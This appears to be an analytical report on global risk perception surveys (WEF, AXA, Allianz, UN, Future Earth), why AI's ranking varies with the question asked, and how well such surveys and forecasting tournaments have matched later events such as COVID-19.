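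The experts are not AI specialists. In the 2025 round, AXA sent the questionnaire to its own staff and to outside contacts, mainly clients and brokers, according to Ipsos' *AXA Future risks survey 2025* (2025). That round ran in May and June. If the 2026 round ran in the same months, its respondents answered before the July break-ins, so something other than the break-ins moved AI to first place.

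AI's rank seems to depend far more on the question asked than on whether experts or members of the public answer it. In the AXA survey, experts and the public ranked the same risks, and their rankings of AI differed by three places in 2025 and by one in 2026. In the Forum's survey, one group of respondents ranked AI eighth, 30th or fifth, depending on the question.

The Forum's ten-year list is the closest match to AXA's question, and the two surveys ranked AI similarly in 2025. AXA's experts put it fourth that spring, and the Forum's respondents put it fifth that autumn. Much of the difference between fifth place and AXA's 2026 result may therefore be a year's change in opinion. The rankings also depend on how each organisation divides up the risks. The Forum's top three ten-year risks are extreme weather, biodiversity loss and changes to Earth systems, while AXA has one item for climate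 change and another for natural resources and biodiversity. If the Forum merged its top three into one risk that stayed first, AI would move from fifth to third without any change in opinion.

Allianz's result is further from the Forum's. Both surveys asked about the year ahead, but Allianz's risk managers ranked AI second, behind cyber incidents, while the Forum's respondents ranked it eighth. The higher rank is unsurprising, because an AI failure could lose a company customers or get it sued without coming close to a global crisis. The Forum also polls academics, officials and campaigners, and the published results don't show whether the gap owes more to the respondents or to the question.

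The Forum's own poll of business leaders, the Executive Opinion Survey, suggests that AI's rank depends on the question asked. In the 2025 round, executives in three of the 116 economies named AI as the top threat to their country over two years, and those in 20 put it among the top five. In South-Eastern Asia it ranked fourth. The global list on which AI came 30th also used a two-year horizon. But many executives can pick a risk as a threat to their own country without that risk getting a high average score for worldwide severity.

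The United Nations survey is the hardest to compare, partly because its best-known figure for AI, 24th place out of 28 risks, is easy to misread. The ranking is for how ready international institutions are for each risk, so respondents thought the world was worse prepared for only four of them. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reported that two of those four were also technological, with a breakdown of cybersecurity ranked 26th and a geo-engineering disaster 27th. The survey also combines AI with other frontier technologies in a single item, as the Forum's did until 2023.

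The United Nations reported that concern about AI and frontier technologies "rose sharply", while inaction on climate change remained the most important risk. Its first report, in 2024, had already placed AI among the "global vulnerabilities", alongside a new pandemic and misinformation. Respondents to the UN survey rate likelihood, severity and timing separately, which is an advantage over the Forum's single score.

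Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026) found that only 9 per cent of AXA's experts who ranked AI among their top risks thought public authorities were well prepared for it. In Europe the figure was 3 per cent. People who consider a risk serious are probably harsher judges of how governments handle it. A year earlier, Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025) found that 33 per cent of the public considered the authorities ready for AI-related risks, about the same share as for climate change.

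## How well risk surveys have matched later events

*Multi-decadal analysis of major global risk assessments reveals consistent biases*, a preprint, is the most direct check on the Forum's record. It compares the likelihoods in the 2006 to 2024 reports with historical shocks and finds "consistent misalignment across most risk categories".

The researchers also compared the text of the reports with the survey answers. The text overemphasised economic matters, gave too little space to environmental and social ones, and underplayed damage to ecosystems. Over the years, the language became more technical, and the Forum's writers came to treat global risks as problems for regulators rather than as reasons for deeper change. The researchers suggest ways to recalibrate the reports to better represent interacting crises. They also warn that reading the reports uncritically can add to the risks.

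Some of this criticism depends on values, since a reader who thinks regulation is the right response won't see a bias. But the gap between the text and the survey matters regardless of the reader's values, because a journalist who relies on the Forum's chapters may form different priorities from the respondents'.

The finding about shocks should lower confidence in the rankings as forecasts, but it can't show how wrong any single rating was. Respondents rated likelihood over ten years, so the period for the 2021 edition, the last to ask about likelihood separately, runs until about 2030. Slow changes such as biodiversity loss don't happen on a particular date. Governments may also act on a warning and prevent the event, which makes the warning look like a false alarm. The comparison also needs a benchmark, such as the assumption that each decade will resemble the last. If that assumption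 would have done no better than the surveys, the shocks may have been hard to predict.

Testing the ratings also requires converting them into probabilities. In 2015, *Failure dynamics of the global risk network* did this for the 50 risks in the 2013 edition, whose likelihood scores ran from 1 to 5. It counted each half-point above 1 as an eighth, so that 1 meant no chance and 5 meant certainty. By the same conversion, the average risk in the 2020 edition, which scored roughly 3.4, had about a 60 per cent chance of occurring within ten years, so about 18 of that year's 30 risks should occur in that time. Whether 18 is too many depends on what counts as an occurrence, since extreme weather, for example, occurs every year if effects in several countries are enough.

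*Evolution of Threats in the Global Risk Network* (2018) compares the researchers' model with 60 alternatives, one of which used only the experts' likelihood estimates. The model they chose also let one risk trigger another. The survey answers may therefore be more informative in combination than any one ranking suggests, although fitting a model to past events is easier than predicting new ones.

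### Infectious disease before and after COVID-19

As early as 2006, the World Economic Forum warned that a "lethal flu" could spread through global travel and disrupt tourism, manufacturing and retail supply chains, according to the preface to *The Global Risks Report 2021* (2021). Pandemics ranked fourth by impact in the 2007 edition and fifth in 2008, according to *Global risks, the macroeconomy, and asset prices*. Infectious disease then stayed out of the top five until 2015, when it ranked second. It had fallen to tenth by the Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2019* (2019).

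| Edition | Risks listed | Rank by impact | Rank by likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 30 | 10th | Outside the top ten |
| 2020 | 30 | 10th | Outside the top ten |
| 2021 | 35 | 1st | 4th |
| 2022 | 37 | 6th (by severity) | Not asked |

The World Economic Forum published *The Global Risks Report 2020* on 15 January 2020, eight days before the lockdown of Wuhan. Knutson (2020) pointed out in *The World Economic Forum on Pandemic Alert* that the report did not mention COVID-19.

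The low likelihood rank was not necessarily a mistake. If a pandemic that severe happens about once a century, the chance of one in any decade is about 10 per cent, and respondents were right to rank it below extreme weather. A single pandemic is not enough evidence that the 10 per cent estimate was too low.

Infectious disease's low rank for impact is harder to defend. In the survey for the 2020 edition, respondents ranked it tenth and failure to act on climate change first. A year before the outbreak, the World Economic Forum (2019) and the Harvard Global Health Institute had estimated that pandemics cost an average of $570 billion a year, similar in scale to estimates for climate change in the coming decades. If two dangers cost about the same on average, the one that strikes less often must do more damage each time. The estimate covers only economic losses, which are just one reason to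 worry about the climate, but it suggests that respondents underrated a pandemic. The previous edition had included a chapter on pandemics, *Going Viral* (World Economic Forum, 2019).

Respondents to the next survey, in 2020, ranked infectious disease fourth by likelihood, but this is little evidence of foresight because the pandemic was already under way. Infectious disease fell to sixth in the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2022* (2022), although reported deaths had reached 5.4 million by then. The Forum had changed the question in the meantime, so the fall does not prove that respondents had become less worried.

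### Do respondents follow the news?

A jump in the rankings after a disaster doesn't prove that respondents merely follow headlines, since it makes sense to learn from a disaster. A better test is whether a risk falls back once the headlines fade, even though the danger remains. Infectious disease ranked second by impact in the survey taken in autumn 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, and tenth four years later, although nothing in those years had made a pandemic much less damaging.

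Rankings of economic risks have also tended to follow recent events. The cost-of-living crisis topped the two-year list in the 2023 edition, after prices had surged, but no economic risk has reached the top ten since the 2024 edition, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026). Misinformation also rose to first place in the first survey after ChatGPT's release. The next edition, due in January 2027, will be another test of this pattern, because the AI break-ins of July 2026 came before the usual autumn survey.

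Respondents have also overlooked dangers that were not yet dominating the news. War between states was not among the ten most severe risks in the 2022 edition, whose survey closed about four months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The World Economic Forum did mention military exercises near the Russian–Ukrainian border in the text of that edition.

Survey respondents have sometimes identified a real risk but misjudged when it would arrive. For the 2021 Global Risks Report, the World Economic Forum asked when each risk would become a critical threat, and about 53 per cent of respondents placed price instability three to five years away. Within about a year, commodity prices had risen by nearly 30 per cent and inflation was accelerating in many countries.

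The Global Risks Report's best-known match with later events is in its 2007 edition, which ranked a collapse in asset prices first by impact and fifth by likelihood shortly before the global financial crisis. A fair assessment also has to include that edition's ranking of a hard landing for China's economy, which it placed one position higher by likelihood. Later editions defined a hard landing as growth below 6 per cent, and China was still growing at 6.6 per cent in 2018.

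### The Forum's own retrospective

In its 2025 edition, the World Economic Forum looked back over 20 years of reports and judged the record more favourably. It averaged each risk's ten-year rank across the editions and measured how much the rank varied. Environmental risks climbed most consistently. Biodiversity loss rose from 37th in 2009 to second in 2025, and extreme weather has been in the top six since 2014. Polarisation rose from 21st in 2012 to eighth in 2025, which the Forum calls a steady indication of where societies were heading.

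These long climbs are better evidence of foresight than a jump after a single disaster. The evidence on war is weaker, because respondents have worried about conflict on and off for two decades and some war was bound to confirm the worry eventually. The Forum nonetheless writes that the wars in Ukraine, the Middle East and Sudan have "validated" respondents' worries about conflict.

Armed conflict rose from 24th to seventh in the Forum's ranking between 2010 and 2011. The Forum suggests that the Syrian civil war was part of the reason, but the war began in March 2011 and that year's edition appeared in January, so respondents could not have been reacting to the war.

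The retrospective is more cautious about technological risks, whose ranks have been among the most volatile, partly because the items keep changing. In 2006 they included nanotechnology and electromagnetic fields. The Forum concludes that technology may be the area to watch most closely for unexpected developments, which is a reason not to give much weight to AI's exact rank on the ten-year list.

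### Scientists and the Forum's respondents

Future Earth, an international network of researchers on global environmental change, ran its own survey of scientists to test whether the Forum's rankings mainly reflected the outlook of business leaders. If they did, scientists should have answered differently. Future Earth's *Global Risks Perceptions Report 2020* (2020) presented the first results as a complement to assessments by other communities. The *Global Risks Perceptions Report 2021* (2021) noted that the picture can change "depending on who and when you ask".

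For the 2021 round, scientists answered the same questions as the Forum's respondents about the likelihood and impact of 35 risks. *Too Big to Ignore* (Wynes, Garard and Fajardo, 2022) found strong agreement between the two groups. Both had become more worried about infectious disease, and both still ranked environmental risks, especially failure to act on climate change, among the most likely and most damaging. They differed mainly in how urgent they considered climate change.

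Environmental specialists were overrepresented among the scientists, which could have explained why the group ranked environmental risks high. Wynes and colleagues checked this with a statistical model and found that a respondent's field did not significantly predict how they rated environmental risks. The Forum's respondents, whose expertise lies mostly in business and economics, also ranked those risks high.

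So the choice between these two groups made little difference for climate change. Both groups may rely on the same reporting, so their agreement doesn't show that either is right. In the scientists' survey, risks that scored high for impact also tended to score high for likelihood, with a correlation of 0.48. Wynes and colleagues suggest that respondents may judge vivid or widely reported dangers more probable, which is known as the availability heuristic. They also suggest that the correlation may not reflect bias, because more damaging risks are more likely to affect several countries and so to count as having occurred.

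The agreement may not extend to AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a US research group, ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests. The median expert gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median superforecaster gave about 2 per cent, so the answer to that question depends heavily on who is asked.

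### Forecasts that can be scored

A severity score combines how bad a risk would be with how likely it is, so no outcome can show whether the resulting rank was right or wrong.

When a forecast gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a fixed date, researchers can score it with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25.

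One question in the 2022 tournament was when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems did so in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3 per cent and the experts at 8.6 per cent, which gives Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. Both groups also underestimated progress on standard AI benchmarks, the superforecasters more than the experts.

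These were bad misses by careful forecasters, and they show that a precise probability is not necessarily accurate. Because the misses are visible, forecasters can learn from them. The two groups were about equally accurate across the tournament's near-term questions, so the results could not show which group was closer to the truth about catastrophe by 2100.

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, launched in 2025. Its researchers regularly ask computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and superforecasters to forecast, for example, how much US electricity AI will use and what share of working hours people will spend using generative AI. They can later check these forecasts against the actual figures. Much of what the Forum means by harm from AI, such as a gradual loss of human influence, is harder to turn into questions that can be checked this way.

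### Delphi studies

When events won't settle a question soon, researchers can still improve how experts reach their judgements. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own, usually over two or more rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague, and the feedback can show experts that they misunderstood a question. The Forum's respondents answer once and don't see each other's reasoning.

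Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) used the method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models of cyberattacks and broke each attack into steps. Experts in a Delphi study then estimated how AI systems with given benchmark scores would change factors such as the number of attackers, the chance of success and the damage. The researchers combined the estimates in a simulation and found that AI helped attackers across the models, though in different ways.

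A reader who disagrees with the result of a Delphi study can find the step they dispute, which is impossible with an average severity score. But a Delphi study takes much more of each expert's time, and experts may converge because they want to agree rather than because they have learned something. Its result can also be as wrong as any other forecast.

### The case for perception surveys

Nobody could run a study of that depth on all 33 of the Forum's risks every year. A questionnaire covers them cheaply in about six weeks and ranks AI alongside war, debt and disease, which specialists rarely do. It also draws on many kinds of respondent, whereas the annual list from Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, reflects only the views of its own analysts. According to the World Academy of Art and Science, that list put a "US political revolution" first in 2026, a more specific risk than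 any in the Forum's rankings.

Accuracy also matters less if the aim is to record what influential people believe. The United Nations' *Global Risk Report* argues that perceptions help set institutions' priorities and determine support for policies. Wynes and colleagues cite evidence that businesses invest more in protecting themselves from natural hazards when they feel more exposed to them. On this view, even a mistaken ranking is useful because it shows where decision-makers may be unprepared. The World Economic Forum's 2022 report, published before ChatGPT came out that year, had no technological risk among the ten most severe over the next ten years. The Forum called this "a possible blind spot".

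If perceptions guide spending and survey respondents follow the news, money will go to preparing for the last disaster. After COVID-19, the World Economic Forum itself warned that the world could end up "planning for the last crisis". A survey can reveal this tendency, but headlines about its top risk may also reinforce it.

One remedy is to publish perceptions next to other evidence. *Misperceptions of Risk*, from Zurich, an insurer and longtime partner in the Forum's report, compares perceptions with data such as a European Commission measure of countries' exposure to epidemics. Another remedy is for pollsters to check their own predictions, as Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Revisiting the forecasts made in the 2019 World Risk Poll report* did for a large international poll of the public. In Eastern Europe, the share of people who felt less safe rose from 21 per cent in 2019 to 27 per cent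 in 2021, as the foundation's earlier report had predicted. This forecast was about opinion rather than events, but later polling could have shown it to be wrong.

The Forum repeats its survey every year, which should be a great advantage in comparing its results with later events, but it has wasted some of that advantage by changing the scales and the list of risks so often. It could keep the present questions fixed and add a few with dates and clear outcomes, such as whether an AI system will cause more than a stated amount of damage by the end of the following year. These would take respondents only a few more minutes, and after two or three editions the Forum would have a track record on AI that anyone could check.
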